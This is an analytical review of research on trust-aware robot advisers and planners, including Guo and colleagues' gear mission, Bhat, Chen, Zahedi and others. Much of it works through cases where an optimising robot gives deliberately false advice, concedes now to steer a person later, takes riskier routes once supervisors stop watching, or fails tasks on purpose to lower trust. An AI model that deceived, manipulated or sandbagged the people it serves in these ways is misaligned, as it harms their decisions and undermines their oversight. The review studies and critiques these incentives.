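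*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) studies how people learn whether to believe, ignore or invert a source. In the experiment, each news station has five experts, who each endorse either a blue or a green policy. Each expert is right 75 per cent of the time at a helpful station, 50 per cent at a random one and 25 per cent at an opposite one. If four of the five endorse blue, the chance that blue is better is 96 per cent for the helpful station, 50 per cent for the random one and 4 per cent for the opposite one. The opposite station is therefore as informative as the helpful one to anyone who knows to invert it, and participants could generally learn to tell such sources apart.

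The random station shows why low trust in a robot need not justify inverting its advice. A soldier may distrust a robot because they think it is usually wrong, or because they think it is only guessing. The opposite of a guess is no better than the guess. Suppose trust of 0.2 means a 20 per cent chance that the robot works perfectly and an 80 per cent chance that it is guessing between the two options. Its advice is then right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time, and a soldier with nothing else to go on should follow it. If this is what trust means, doing the opposite never improves the soldier's chances, however low trust falls. For inverting to pay, the robot has to be wrong more often than a coin toss would be, perhaps because of a reversed signal or because someone designed it to mislead. (Some models have people infer the robot's aims from what it does.)

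Trust in the Beta model is not the chance that the robot's advice is right. The gear mission's weights count failures double, so trust in a robot that is right 60 per cent of the time settles at 0.43. A soldier who took that to mean the advice was usually wrong, and always did the opposite, would be right only 40 per cent of the time. The same mistake is possible with any robot that is right between half and two-thirds of the time, because trust in it settles below 0.5.

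In the gear mission, threat levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and an honest robot, which always recommends what its scan favours, is right about three times in four. A soldier who starts at (50, 100), with trust of 0.33, would choose correctly at about 42 per cent of buildings under the reverse-psychology rule and about 69 per cent under Guo and colleagues' disuse rule. The distrustful soldier in this mission therefore has no good reason to do the opposite of what an honest robot recommends.

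### More options and other information

Guo and colleagues illustrate reverse psychology with a robot that recommends going east and a person who goes west. At a crossroads, the person could also reject the advice by going north or south, and the model doesn't specify which. Low trust is also not necessarily a reason to avoid the recommended road. Suppose that one of *n* roads is right, and that the person believes the recommendation is right with probability *t* and knows nothing else about the roads. Each of the other roads is then right with probability (1 − *t*)/(*n* − 1), so the recommended road is the best choice whenever *t* is above 1/*n*. If trust is 0.2 and there are four roads, each of the others has a 27 per cent chance of being right, so avoiding the recommended one helps a little. With ten roads, each of the others has only a 9 per cent chance, so the person should take the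 recommended road, which has a 20 per cent chance.

The bounded-rationality disuse model extends easily to more than two actions because it doesn't require each action to have an opposite. As Bhat and colleagues point out, more actions only add terms to the sum in the softmax. Their trust dynamics model is harder to extend because it evaluates advice by comparing two actions. With four roads, it isn't obvious whether recommending the second-best one should count as a success. In their 2024 study, Bhat and colleagues add that people may be satisfied with an option that is good enough, which would make success even harder to define.

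Soldiers also usually know something about the building apart from what the robot tells them, and they have to weigh that against its advice. Suppose that the intelligence estimate puts the chance of a threat at 70 per cent, and that a robot whose advice is right only 20 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a threat, warns of a gunman. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a threat falls to 37 per cent, which is below the 47 per cent at which the gear becomes worth wearing, so the soldier should leave it off. If the robot's advice is right 40 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 61 per cent and the soldier should wear the gear. When the two possible mistakes are about equally bad and the soldier's own information is more reliable than the inverted advice, the soldier should follow that information and can ignore the robot, because inverting its advice would never improve the decision.

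A single trust score can also hide the fact that one kind of advice is worth following. In a town where one building in ten has a gunman, a robot might detect every gunman but also raise the alarm at 90 per cent of safe buildings. Its advice would be right at only 19 per cent of all buildings. A soldier who always did the opposite would be right at 81 per cent, but one who never wore the gear would be right at 90 per cent. The difference comes from the few buildings that the robot declares safe, because it is always right about those and a soldier who does the opposite puts the gear on for no reason.

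Participants in Bhat and colleagues' 2024 study saw the drone's estimate of the threat and the average search time with and without the armoured vehicle, as well as the recommendation. Bhat and colleagues think this information was usually enough for people to decide for themselves, which would explain why participants performed similarly with three differently programmed advisers.

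## How does the robot's best advice change with the model of the person?

The reward in the gear mission counts only the soldier's health and time, so the robot gains nothing from honesty itself. It recommends whichever option it expects to lead to the higher reward, and that depends on how the soldier will react. Guo and colleagues calculated the robot's best policy under each of two models of the soldier, reverse psychology and disuse, and kept the rest of the mission the same.

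The team searches 15 buildings. Each building's chance of containing a threat is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and neither the soldier nor the robot knows it exactly. Both have the intelligence estimate, and the robot also has a more accurate estimate from its scan. As before, the loss at a building with a threat is 61 with the gear and 110 without it, and the loss at a safe building is 50 with the gear and 6 without it.

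The robot makes a fresh plan at each building. It uses the intelligence estimate for buildings it hasn't scanned yet, and applies the discount of 0.9 to their costs. The team's score is the total cost of all 15 buildings with a minus sign in front and no discounting, so −700 is better than −800. (The worked figures below are calculations from the published settings and formulas, except where the text credits them to a paper.)

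### One building

If *p* is the chance of a threat, the expected cost is 50 + 11*p* with the gear and 6 + 104*p* without it. The difference between the two is what the soldier's choice is worth:

$$D = |93p - 44|$$

At a 90 per cent chance of a threat, the expected costs are 59.9 and 99.6, so *D* is 39.7. At 50 per cent, *D* is only 2.5, so the choice hardly matters.

Suppose this is the last building, so that the robot has no reason to care about the soldier's trust afterwards. Under the reverse-psychology model, a soldier with trust *t* takes the better action with probability *t* if the robot recommends it, and with probability 1 − *t* if the robot recommends the worse one. The expected saving from honest advice, compared with false advice, is therefore

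$$\big[t-(1-t)\big]D=(2t-1)D$$

This is negative whenever trust is below 0.5. Under the disuse model, let *q* be the chance that the soldier's own judgement picks the better action. Honest advice leads to the better action with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*, and false advice with probability (1 − *t*)*q*, so the saving is

$$\big[t+(1-t)q-(1-t)q\big]D=tD$$

This is never negative. At the building with a 90 per cent chance of a threat, a soldier with trust of one third who uses reverse psychology has an expected cost of 86.4 if the robot recommends the gear and 73.1 if it recommends going without. False advice saves 13.2 points. For a soldier who follows the disuse model, false advice costs 13.2 points instead. (The two amounts are equal only because trust happens to be one third.)

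The disuse result does not depend on *q*, the quality of the soldier's own judgement. A soldier who has stopped listening will do the same thing whatever the robot recommends, however good or bad their judgement is. The advice makes a difference only if the soldier follows it, so the robot's best choice is to give the right advice.

But the benefit of honesty, *tD*, shrinks as trust falls. If the soldier never listens, the robot loses nothing by giving false advice, so even a small reason to mislead could make false advice the robot's best choice.

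### The buildings still to come

With more buildings ahead, the robot also has to consider how its advice will change the soldier's trust. The table gives the expected cost of a building at different levels of trust if the robot gives whichever advice works best. The figures are averages over all threat levels and assume the robot knows each one exactly.

| Trust | Reverse psychology | Disuse |
|---|---|---|
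| 0 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| 0.2 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.8 | 47.0 |
| 0.8 | 49.8 | 45.9 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 45.1 |

Under the disuse model, the cost falls steadily as trust rises, so the robot always has an incentive to increase trust. Under the reverse psychology model, the cost depends on how far trust is from 0.5. At 0.5, the soldier is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite, so the advice has no influence. At zero, the soldier always does the opposite, so the robot can steer them as easily as someone who always obeys.

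*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), a study of advisers who worry about their reputation, describes a harmless kind of misstatement in which the listener knows how to invert the message, so no information is lost. This would apply to a soldier with zero trust, since the robot could say the opposite of what it meant. At trust of 0.2, the soldier still takes the false advice literally one time in five, and the expected cost rises by almost five points.

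Guo and colleagues chart the robot's policy for eight of the 15 buildings, with the soldier's good experience along one axis and bad experience along the other. Trust is 0.5 along the 45-degree line, where the two totals are equal. Under reverse psychology, the robot's recommendation switches at about this line. The charts of expected reward are nearly symmetrical around it, so the robot can expect almost as much reward when trust is low as when it is high. The recommendation switches there because Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of following the advice equals trust. With a different rule, it would switch at the level of trust where the soldier is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite.

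Below the line, false advice makes later false advice more effective. Suppose a soldier with totals of (50, 100) reaches the building with a 90 per cent chance of a threat, and the robot recommends going without the gear. The soldier will probably wear it anyway. Nine times in ten there is a threat, so the advice proves wrong and trust drops from 0.33 to 0.29. The soldier is then more likely to do the opposite of what the robot recommends at the next building, so false advice will work better there. Trust falls even if the soldier ignored the advice and stayed safe, because only the accuracy of the advice affects trust.

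In every chart except the one for the last building, the robot switches at a trust level slightly above 0.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the heavier weight on failures. From (100, 100), a failure lowers trust to 0.455, while a success raises it only to 0.524. The failure moves trust nearly twice as far from 0.5, where the soldier is least useful to the robot.

Suppose the robot is at (100, 100), facing a 90 per cent chance of a threat, with one more building to come. Both recommendations have the same expected result now, but false advice reduces the average loss at the next building by about 0.4 points. That is tiny compared with an average loss of about 57, but an optimal policy picks the better option however small the difference.

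The robot can use existing distrust or create more of it. At the last building, a robot that advises a distrustful soldier against the gear is only using existing distrust, because it gains nothing by adding to it. The clearest case of creating distrust is in the narrow range of trust just above 0.5. The soldier is then still slightly more likely to follow the robot than to do the opposite, so false advice leads to a worse result at the current building on average. The robot gives it only because lower trust will lead to better results later.

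At lower levels of trust, the robot has both reasons to give false advice. Even a robot that planned only for the current building would give false advice at these levels, and the soldier's trust would fall as a side effect. The downward spiral can therefore happen even if the robot isn't planning to lower the soldier's trust.

### Results over whole missions

Guo and colleagues then simulated complete missions, 10,000 for each combination of settings. The table shows their results when the robot assumed the right model of the soldier and sought only the mission reward. The "accurate" robot's scan was much better than the intelligence estimate, and the "inaccurate" robot's was no better.

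| Robot's and soldier's model | Starting trust | Score, inaccurate robot | Score, accurate robot | Final trust, accurate robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | 0.67 | −816 | −798 | 0.60 |
| Reverse psychology | 0.33 | −791 | −768 | 0.22 |
| Disuse | 0.67 | −723 | −700 | 0.63 |
| Disuse | 0.33 | −727 | −711 | 0.48 |

Trust in the accurate robot started at 0.33 and ended at 0.22 under reverse psychology and 0.48 under disuse. Under reverse psychology, the robot probably gave false advice almost throughout, because doing so at all 15 buildings would have brought trust to about 0.21 under the update rule. Honest advice would have raised trust to 0.48, the same as in the disuse simulation.

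Under reverse psychology, the team did better when the soldier began with low trust (−768) than with high trust (−798). Guo and colleagues attribute this to the larger effect of failures on trust, which lets a manipulative robot quickly bring the soldier's trust to a level that makes the soldier easy to steer.

The long-run level of trust is also part of the explanation. An honest robot in this mission is right about three times in four. Because failures count double, trust in it drifts towards 0.6, close to the 0.5 level at which advice has no effect. A robot that always gives false advice is right only one time in four, and trust in it drifts towards 0.14. This is much further from 0.5, so the misled soldier becomes much more predictable than one who hears the truth. A soldier whose trust starts at 0.67 is on average harder to steer by the end of the mission, even though the robot has mostly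 been honest.

The robot probably became manipulative in some of the missions that began with high trust too. Final trust varied more under the reverse-psychology model (a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.08 under the disuse model) and was slightly lower on average. Three failures at the start of a mission lower a soldier's trust from 0.67 to 0.48. A robot with the reverse-psychology model then has reason to stop being honest, while one with the disuse model would try to regain the soldier's trust.

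A more accurate scan improved the score in every row of the table. The improvement was 23 points when the robot was paired with a distrustful reverse-psychology soldier. That robot has to work out the right answer in order to recommend the wrong one, so a more accurate scan helps it deceive the soldier more effectively.

False advice works better than the truth for this soldier. At trust of 0.33, the expected loss per building is about 52.9 with false advice and 60.6 with honest advice. But the −768 doesn't show that manipulation is good for the team, because this soldier decides so poorly that even an accurate robot can't make up for it. A soldier who ignored the robot and followed the intelligence estimate, as in the disuse model, would score about −735 on average, better than any of the reverse-psychology teams. One who put the gear on at every building would score about −830.

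The simulated soldier also never notices a pattern or changes strategy during the mission. Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation may look useful in the short term but could eventually make people stop using the robot, an effect their simulation therefore cannot show. They propose a bonus for gaining trust as a remedy. Scores had a standard deviation of roughly 140 points, so luck matters more than the choice of model in any single mission. The differences in the table are still reliable as averages, with standard errors below 1.5.

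### A robot that thinks it knows better

Guo and colleagues found that the robot did not manipulate the soldier under the disuse model. They attribute this to the soldier having their own way of reasoning. The single-building result suggests part of the reason, which is that honest advice saves *tD*. Over a longer mission, the robot also benefits from being trusted, and honest advice usually builds more trust because it is right more often.

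The two aims conflict only when the chance of a threat is between about 47 and 50 per cent. In that range, the gear is a slightly better choice but will probably look like a mistake. False advice there would do little harm, because the options differ by at most 2.5 points.

The robot values trust only if it expects the soldier to do better by following it than by deciding alone. It expects this in the simulations because it treats its own scan as the truth. Its honesty depends on this belief, whether or not the belief is correct. The inaccurate robot's scan was no better than the intelligence, but the robot planned as if the scan were right, and the soldier's trust still rose from 0.33 to 0.45.

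Guo and colleagues also reversed the assumption by making the planner treat the intelligence estimate as the true threat level. The robot then preferred the soldier to decide alone, and low trust became more valuable than high trust. Their paper gives no figures for this version, and the result cannot hold for every robot that has access to the estimate. If a 70 per cent estimate is correct, wearing the gear has an expected cost of 57.7, while wearing it only 70 per cent of the time has an expected cost of 64.0. A robot that based its advice on the same estimate would therefore still be worth following. The robot has reason to prefer low trust when the person has better information that the robot cannot use in its advice.

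*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order but ignores that some items can be folded or squashed. Workers sometimes fit the order into a smaller box. The paper also cites a study in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time and reduced profitability by almost 6 per cent. A planner that misjudges whether the person or the algorithm is better informed could therefore aim for too much trust or too little.

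In the gear mission, a robot that aims to be ignored must still recommend either wearing the gear or leaving it off. Its quickest way to lower trust is to give advice that will probably turn out wrong. Under the disuse model, the immediate loss from doing this is *tD*, which shrinks as trust falls. A third option, such as telling the soldier that the intelligence is more reliable than the scan, would let the robot reduce its influence without misleading anyone.

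The robot may also need to find out which action is best. *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits* (Cai and Zhang, 2024) analyses an adviser that repeatedly recommends one of several options with unknown average rewards. The person behaves as in the disuse model, and their trust rises when the adviser recommends an option in their "trust set" and falls when it recommends any other.

The upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard learning method, tries options that might turn out to be good even if they do not look best so far. Cai and Zhang prove that it can spend so long on options outside the trust set that trust falls almost to zero, and from then on the person mostly follows their own policy. The total reward lost, compared with always taking the best option, then grows almost in proportion to the length of the interaction.

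Cai and Zhang's alternative first recommends every option equally often and uses the person's responses to work out which options belong to the trust set. It then discards the rest and looks for the best option among those that remain. Its loss grows roughly with the square root of the interaction's length. The proof assumes that the trust set contains at least one of the best options, so building trust and giving good advice are compatible. If a person distrusted the only good option, the algorithm would discard it and keep recommending things the person already liked.

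### A robot with different values

Bhat and colleagues say that their bounded-rationality disuse model removes the manipulation problem when the robot and the person have the same values, and that the robot then needs no extra reward for gaining trust. If the values differ, the one-building result still holds. By the robot's own values, recommending the action it prefers still saves *tD*. But that recommendation may lower the person's trust, which gives the robot a reason to please the person now and steer them later.

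For example, suppose the robot gives time a weight of 0.2 and the soldier gives it 0.5. By the soldier's values, the gear is never worth the delay. Suppose also that the soldier never wears it when deciding alone, and counts any recommendation to wear it as a failure and any recommendation to go without it as a success. At the current building, the robot prefers the gear, and it calculates the difference between the options as *D*<sub>now</sub>. The soldier's totals are (100, 100).

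If the robot recommends the gear, the soldier wears it half the time. If the robot recommends going without, the soldier never wears it, so this concession costs the robot 0.5 × *D*<sub>now</sub>. The concession leaves trust at 0.524, where recommending the gear would have left it at 0.455. At the next building, the extra trust makes the soldier 6.9 percentage points more likely to wear the gear if the robot recommends it. The concession therefore pays if

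$$0.069\,D_{\text{later}} > 0.5\,D_{\text{now}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{D_{\text{later}}}{D_{\text{now}}} > 7.2$$

This calculation leaves out discounting and any further changes in trust. If the next building has a 90 per cent chance of a threat, the robot should give way at the current building when the chance there is between 47 and 53 per cent. Above 53 per cent, the robot would lose more than it gained by giving way.

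The benefit of a concession can also build up gradually over several buildings with the same stakes. If the robot recommends the gear at all of them, trust keeps falling but stays higher than it would have without the concession. With no discounting, it takes 12 later buildings to make up for the initial loss. With the mission's discount factor of 0.9, the 14 buildings after the first are not enough.

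At these settings, then, the robot's incentive to concede is fairly small. It grows when trust is low, because the robot gives up less by conceding if the soldier will probably ignore its advice anyway. At (40, 160), where trust is 0.2, later stakes need to be only about 3.6 times as high as the present ones for conceding to be the better choice.

The concession is false advice by the robot's values but good advice by the soldier's, so the soldier would have no reason to complain even after the search. The soldier has reason to object only later, when the robot uses the trust it has gained to recommend something the soldier considers a waste of time.

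Economists studied this pattern long before trust-aware robots existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models advisers whose motives are uncertain. They gain credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when they benefit from exploiting it. Morris describes later work by Bénabou and Laroque in which an adviser whose interests are opposed to the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build credibility and sometimes lies to exploit it.

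A robot can plan such a concession only if it knows that the person's values differ from its own. In one strategy that Bhat and colleagues tested, the robot learns how the person weighs health and time and uses this to predict their trust and behaviour, but it still plans for its own reward. A robot that learns a person's values may therefore still be dishonest with them if it doesn't adopt those values as its own goal.

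### How differing values affect trust

Bhat and colleagues simulated the armoured-vehicle mission to see how trust changes when the human and the robot have different values. They measured trust at the end of the mission and did not count false advice, so the simulation tests only part of the argument. Entering a house without the vehicle when a threat is present reduces health by 10 units, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time. The human and the robot each give health a weight between 0 and 1 and give the rest to time. Bhat and colleagues ran the simulation with a threat in 30 per cent of houses on average, and again with 70 per cent.

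Final trust depended on the combination of the human's and the robot's weights, and it could be very low when a cautious human worked with a risk-taking robot or a risk-taking human with a cautious robot. The gap in trust between well-matched and badly matched pairs was larger at 70 per cent than at 30. Bhat and colleagues conclude that shared values are generally good for trust but matter less when risk is low.

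The losses set in the simulation help to explain this. A robot that gives health and time equal weight never recommends the vehicle, because using it always loses 10 units of time, while going without it only risks losing 10 units of health. For a partner who gives health a weight of 0.7, this advice fails at a house with a threat, where the weighted loss is 7 without the vehicle and 3 with it. At a safe house, the advice succeeds. The robot therefore fails this person at 30 per cent of houses in the safer town and 70 per cent in the more dangerous one. If successes and failures counted equally, trust would settle at 0.7 in the safer town and 0.3 in the other. A partner who gives health a weight of only 0.3 would be satisfied every time, because for them the vehicle is never worth using.

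Bhat and colleagues compared this fixed robot with an adaptive one, which learned the human's weights and adopted them. People who cared more about time trusted the two robots about equally. Among people who cared more about health, the adaptive robot kept their trust, while the fixed robot lost trust, and lost more as the threat level rose.

Trust could also be low when the human and the robot had exactly the same values, if both were extremely cautious. A robot with a health weight of 0.95 should recommend the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5 per cent, so it recommends it at almost every house. In a low-risk town most of those houses are safe, and the simulated human, who judges by outcomes, sees the robot repeatedly wasting time. Bhat and colleagues therefore doubt that a robot should always copy a person's values completely, and suggest looking for a middle ground.

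An automated car that merges among human drivers faces a related trade-off. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, the car can keep its influence over those drivers by being unpredictable, but erratic driving makes people trust it less. In a user study, people trusted the paper's lane-merging controller more than controllers designed only for influence. It also avoided the loss in task performance seen with controllers designed only for trust.

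### When shared values are not enough

In the gear mission, the soldier's choice at one building has no effect on the threat or the costs at the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study tasks in which one decision affects the next. They show that the best advice can differ from the best decision, even though their adviser shares the person's goal and the person behaves as in the disuse model with constant trust.

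In one example, a doctor has a familiar treatment that reliably leads to a good result. A new treatment brings a small extra benefit, but then leads to the same good result only if the doctor makes the right choice at the next step. The doctor's usual choice at that step leads to a bad result. With the example's settings and a discount of 0.5, recommending the new treatment is worth 0.55 if the doctor always follows the advice, compared with 0.50 for the familiar one. If the doctor follows each recommendation 90 per cent of the time, recommending the new treatment is worth only 0.455. The new treatment is the better recommendation only when the doctor follows the advice more than 95 per cent of the time.

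An adviser that recommends the familiar treatment expects this doctor to do better with it, so the advice is not false. But it would be the wrong answer for a doctor who asked which treatment was best and meant to follow the plan to the end. The formula *tD* still applies if *D* includes the effects of what the person will probably do afterwards. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring those later steps can lead to arbitrarily worse outcomes. Recommending the plan that is best for a perfect follower can leave the person much worse off than having no adviser.

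A person may also not know that the adviser shares their values. Morris analyses an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but might be mistaken for someone biased towards one option. Recommending that option damages the adviser's reputation even if the advice turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would recommend it more often.

The lost reputation reduces the adviser's influence later. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and the adviser's information is right 90 per cent of the time. If the decision maker is certain that the adviser is unbiased, a recommendation pointing to one outcome raises their estimate of it from 50 to 90 per cent. If they think there is an even chance that the adviser is biased towards that outcome, the same recommendation raises their estimate only to 63 per cent. An unbiased adviser may therefore lie now to be believed later. Morris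 shows that when future decisions matter enough, the advice conveys no information.

A soldier might similarly suspect that the robot's makers set it to warn too often, perhaps to avoid blame for injuries. Even a correct warning could then make the soldier more suspicious, and a robot that shared the soldier's values might withhold a correct warning to protect its influence. This could not happen in Guo and colleagues' model, where correct advice always raises trust.

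## When does a robot build trust first, and when does it fail on purpose?

In the supervisor setting, a person leaves the robot alone if they trust it and takes over if they don't. The team therefore gains from more trust when the robot is better at the job than the person thinks, and from less trust when it is worse. Chen and colleagues worked out that a competent table-clearing robot should build trust before it reaches for the riskiest object, while an incompetent one may fail on purpose to lower trust.

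The robot clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, one at a time, and the person can take over for any of them. The team's reward depends on the result.

| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success earns more than a takeover because it saves the person work. If the robot drops the glass with probability *f*, leaving the glass to it has an expected reward of

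$$3(1-f)-9f = 3-12f$$

The person should therefore take over if the robot drops the glass more than 25 per cent of the time. (The worked figures here and below are calculations from the published settings, except where the text credits them to a paper.)

### Bottles first, glass last

Chen and colleagues gave the planner the two models they had learned from 222 online participants, one of how trust changes and one of when people intervene. The planner keeps a probability for each whole-number level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities based on whether the person intervenes. When the robot never drops anything, the planner usually starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last.

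Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person first gives the robot a 50 per cent chance of succeeding with any object, and that watching it move three bottles raises this to 80 per cent. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot then rises from 5 to 65 per cent, and the expected reward from the glass rises from 0.14 to 1.94. Moving the bottles while trust is low sacrifices little reward, because people mostly leave bottles to the robot anyway. Even if the person's confidence stayed at 50 per cent for all three bottles, the loss would be only 0.2.

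Chen and colleagues' comparison planner, which they call myopic, assumes that the person's trust in the robot never changes. Under that assumption waiting has no benefit, so the planner takes the objects in order of reward: the glass, then the can, then the bottles.

Chen and colleagues compared the two planners in an online experiment with 201 people, who watched videos of the arm, and in a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real arm. Each person worked with only one planner. Participants also rated their trust, but neither planner received the ratings.

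Teams with the trust-aware planner earned significantly more reward than teams with the myopic planner, both online (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006) and with the real arm (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). *F* is the size of the difference between the groups relative to the variation within them, and *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the planners were equally good. The gain came from fewer interventions. Online, people took over the can 54 per cent less often and the glass 31 per cent less often. With the real arm, nobody took over the can, and takeovers of the glass fell by 71 per cent.

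The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention lost a reward and reducing interventions could only improve the result. The two planners also took the objects in different orders, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the order from the effect of estimating trust. A robot that always took the bottles first, without estimating anyone's trust, might have done just as well, but neither experiment included one.

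Average trust did not differ significantly between the planners, even though people intervened much less with one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because early successes have a large effect on trust. Some people let the myopic robot take the glass at the very start, and seeing it succeed raised their trust a lot. This raised the average enough to make up for the people who had stepped in and so had seen no success.

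The reward depends on how much people trust the robot when it reaches for the glass. The myopic robot reached for it at the start, before people had seen what the robot could do. The trust-aware robot waited until after several successes, so it could face fewer interventions even if average trust changed in much the same way in both groups.

### Can easy successes win back lost trust?

Starting with easy objects may work better for building trust than for repairing it. In *When To Seek Help*, a robot arm collects objects from grocery shelves, and an object counts as hard if an obstacle blocks the direct path to it. The model has only two levels of trust, high and low, and its estimates come from 33 people. Success with an easy object kept high trust high but never raised low trust, while success with a hard object raised low trust with a probability of 0.64. Failure with an easy object was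 also more damaging, lowering high trust with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a hard object.

These estimates suggest that a robot would struggle to win back a distrustful person with bottles, but it is still unclear whether easy successes can repair trust. A model with only two levels of trust cannot show a small rise, and a follow-up study by the same research group found no such difference between easy and hard successes. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) asked 11 people to rate their trust on an 11-point scale after every object. In its model, a person keeps 92 per cent of their previous trust after each event, and the event then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. An easy success adds 0.76 and a hard one adds 0.78.

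### Doing what the person expects

A robot can also build trust by behaving as the person expects, even if it knows a better way to do the job. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot whose supervisor has a different map of the building. The robot's most efficient route may look wasteful or even impossible on the supervisor's map. The robot can take that route, which may alarm a supervisor who is watching, or take the less efficient route that the supervisor expects.

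In the tested version, trust has four levels, and the supervisor is less likely to watch the robot at higher levels. If the robot follows the plan the supervisor expects, trust rises by one level unless it is already at the top. If the robot follows its most efficient plan instead, a supervisor who is watching loses one level of trust. A supervisor who isn't watching learns only that the robot reached its goal, so their trust rises by one level.

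Under most of the settings Zahedi and colleagues tried, the best policy was for the robot to follow the plan the human expected at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient plan at the two higher ones. They also simulated a Mars rover whose astronaut supervisor wrongly believes the rover must empty its store before collecting another sample. In that simulation, the best policy switched to the more efficient plan only at the highest level of trust. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for always doing what the astronaut expected.

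Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. Those who labelled images lost 200 points if the robot failed. The total cost of the robot's plans and the time people spent watching averaged 156 with the trust-aware planner and 3,170 with a robot that always followed the expected plan.

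Most of that difference comes from the map for the highest level of trust, where the expected plan costs 500 and the cheapest plan costs 19. On the other three maps, the plans differ by between 2 and 9. A robot that always does what people expect soon reaches the highest level and then incurs a cost of 500 every round. The published test statistic for the difference, *t* = 9.63, also does not fit the published standard deviations, which imply a value of about 3 at most. The trust-aware planner probably did lower costs, but the size of the saving depends more on the highest-trust map than on the method.

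The findings on trust do not depend on these costs. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware planner, 0.55 with a robot that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took its lowest-cost route. Trust grew at a similar rate with the trust-aware planner and the robot that always followed the expected plan, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Zahedi and colleagues excluded people who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that they had not seen enough of its behaviour. This may also have removed the people who were quickest to trust it.

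The low-effort plans work because people check less often as their trust grows. In the data from the other three robots, people watched in about 72 per cent of rounds at the lowest level of trust and 23 per cent at the highest. This does no harm if the robot's map is correct, which Zahedi and colleagues assume. They note that a robot whose map might be wrong would also have to consider failures that nobody is watching to stop. Adding a large penalty for such failures could keep the planner from building complete trust. Their planner also requires a measure of the person's trust, which came from a questionnaire after each round.

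### A robot that drops the glass

Chen and colleagues also calculated the best policy for a robot that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. Letting this robot try the glass is worth 3 − 12 × 0.9 = −7.8, so the person needs to take over. The robot now reaches for the glass first, because trust is lowest at the start and the person is most likely to step in then.

They then let the robot fail on purpose with any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now starts with the can. If the person takes over, the planner infers that trust is already low, and the robot later goes for the glass without failing on purpose. If the person doesn't intervene, the planner infers that trust is high, and the robot fails with the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass, by which time the person is likely to intervene.

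The can is a good test because a person's response to it depends strongly on trust. Suppose the planner assigns equal probability to two types of person, one who gives the robot an 80 per cent chance of success and one who gives it 50 per cent. If the person leaves the can to the robot, the probability that they are the more confident type rises to 72 per cent. If they take over, it falls to 30 per cent. Leaving a bottle to the robot would raise it only to 53 per cent at the original reward, because both types are almost equally willing to do that. Leaving the glass would reveal the most, raising the probability to 93 per cent, but the robot would have to try the glass for the planner to get that result.

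Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points. Each percentage point taken off the chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot saves 0.078 points. The failures therefore pay if they reduce that chance by at least

$$\frac{0.9}{7.8}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percentage points. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because people take over some of the bottles anyway. If they left two in three to the robot, the expected loss would be 0.6 and a fall of about 8 points would be enough. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the failures could cost up to 3 points, and the chance would have to fall by 38 points. Deliberate failure is therefore attractive in this example partly because Chen and colleagues made the bottles worth so little.

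A small drop in a person's estimate of the robot's chance of success is enough to cause a fall of 12 points. In the model, a person who thinks the robot has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding with the glass leaves it alone 65 per cent of the time. If their estimate drops to 76 per cent, they leave it alone only 53 per cent of the time. People in the model are this sensitive because the stakes with the glass are so high.

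The tactic also makes sense only if the robot is quite bad at handling the glass. Wasting three bottles to avoid one attempt at the glass can be worthwhile only if 12*f* − 3 is more than 0.9, which means the robot drops the glass more than 32.5 per cent of the time. A robot that drops it 30 per cent of the time should still prefer the person to take over, but three deliberate failures would lose more than they could save.

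Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations each of this policy and one designed to maximise trust. The average rewards were −1.36 and −1.65 respectively, a statistically significant difference. The reported *F* value implies that rewards varied by nearly five points from one run to the next, so the advantage of 0.29 is small and often wouldn't be noticeable in a single task.

The comparison shows that maximising trust can make a team perform worse, but it does not measure how much the deliberate failures contribute. Measuring that would require a comparison with a planner that sought the same reward but never failed on purpose. The trust-maximising robot's score of −1.65 may give a rough idea of how such a planner would do, because that robot starts with the glass, as the reward-seeking planner did before it could fail deliberately.

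Chen and colleagues computed the policy of deliberate failure but did not test it on people. The closest experiment is in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), where a robot unbalanced a simulated pendulum on purpose to get people to take over.

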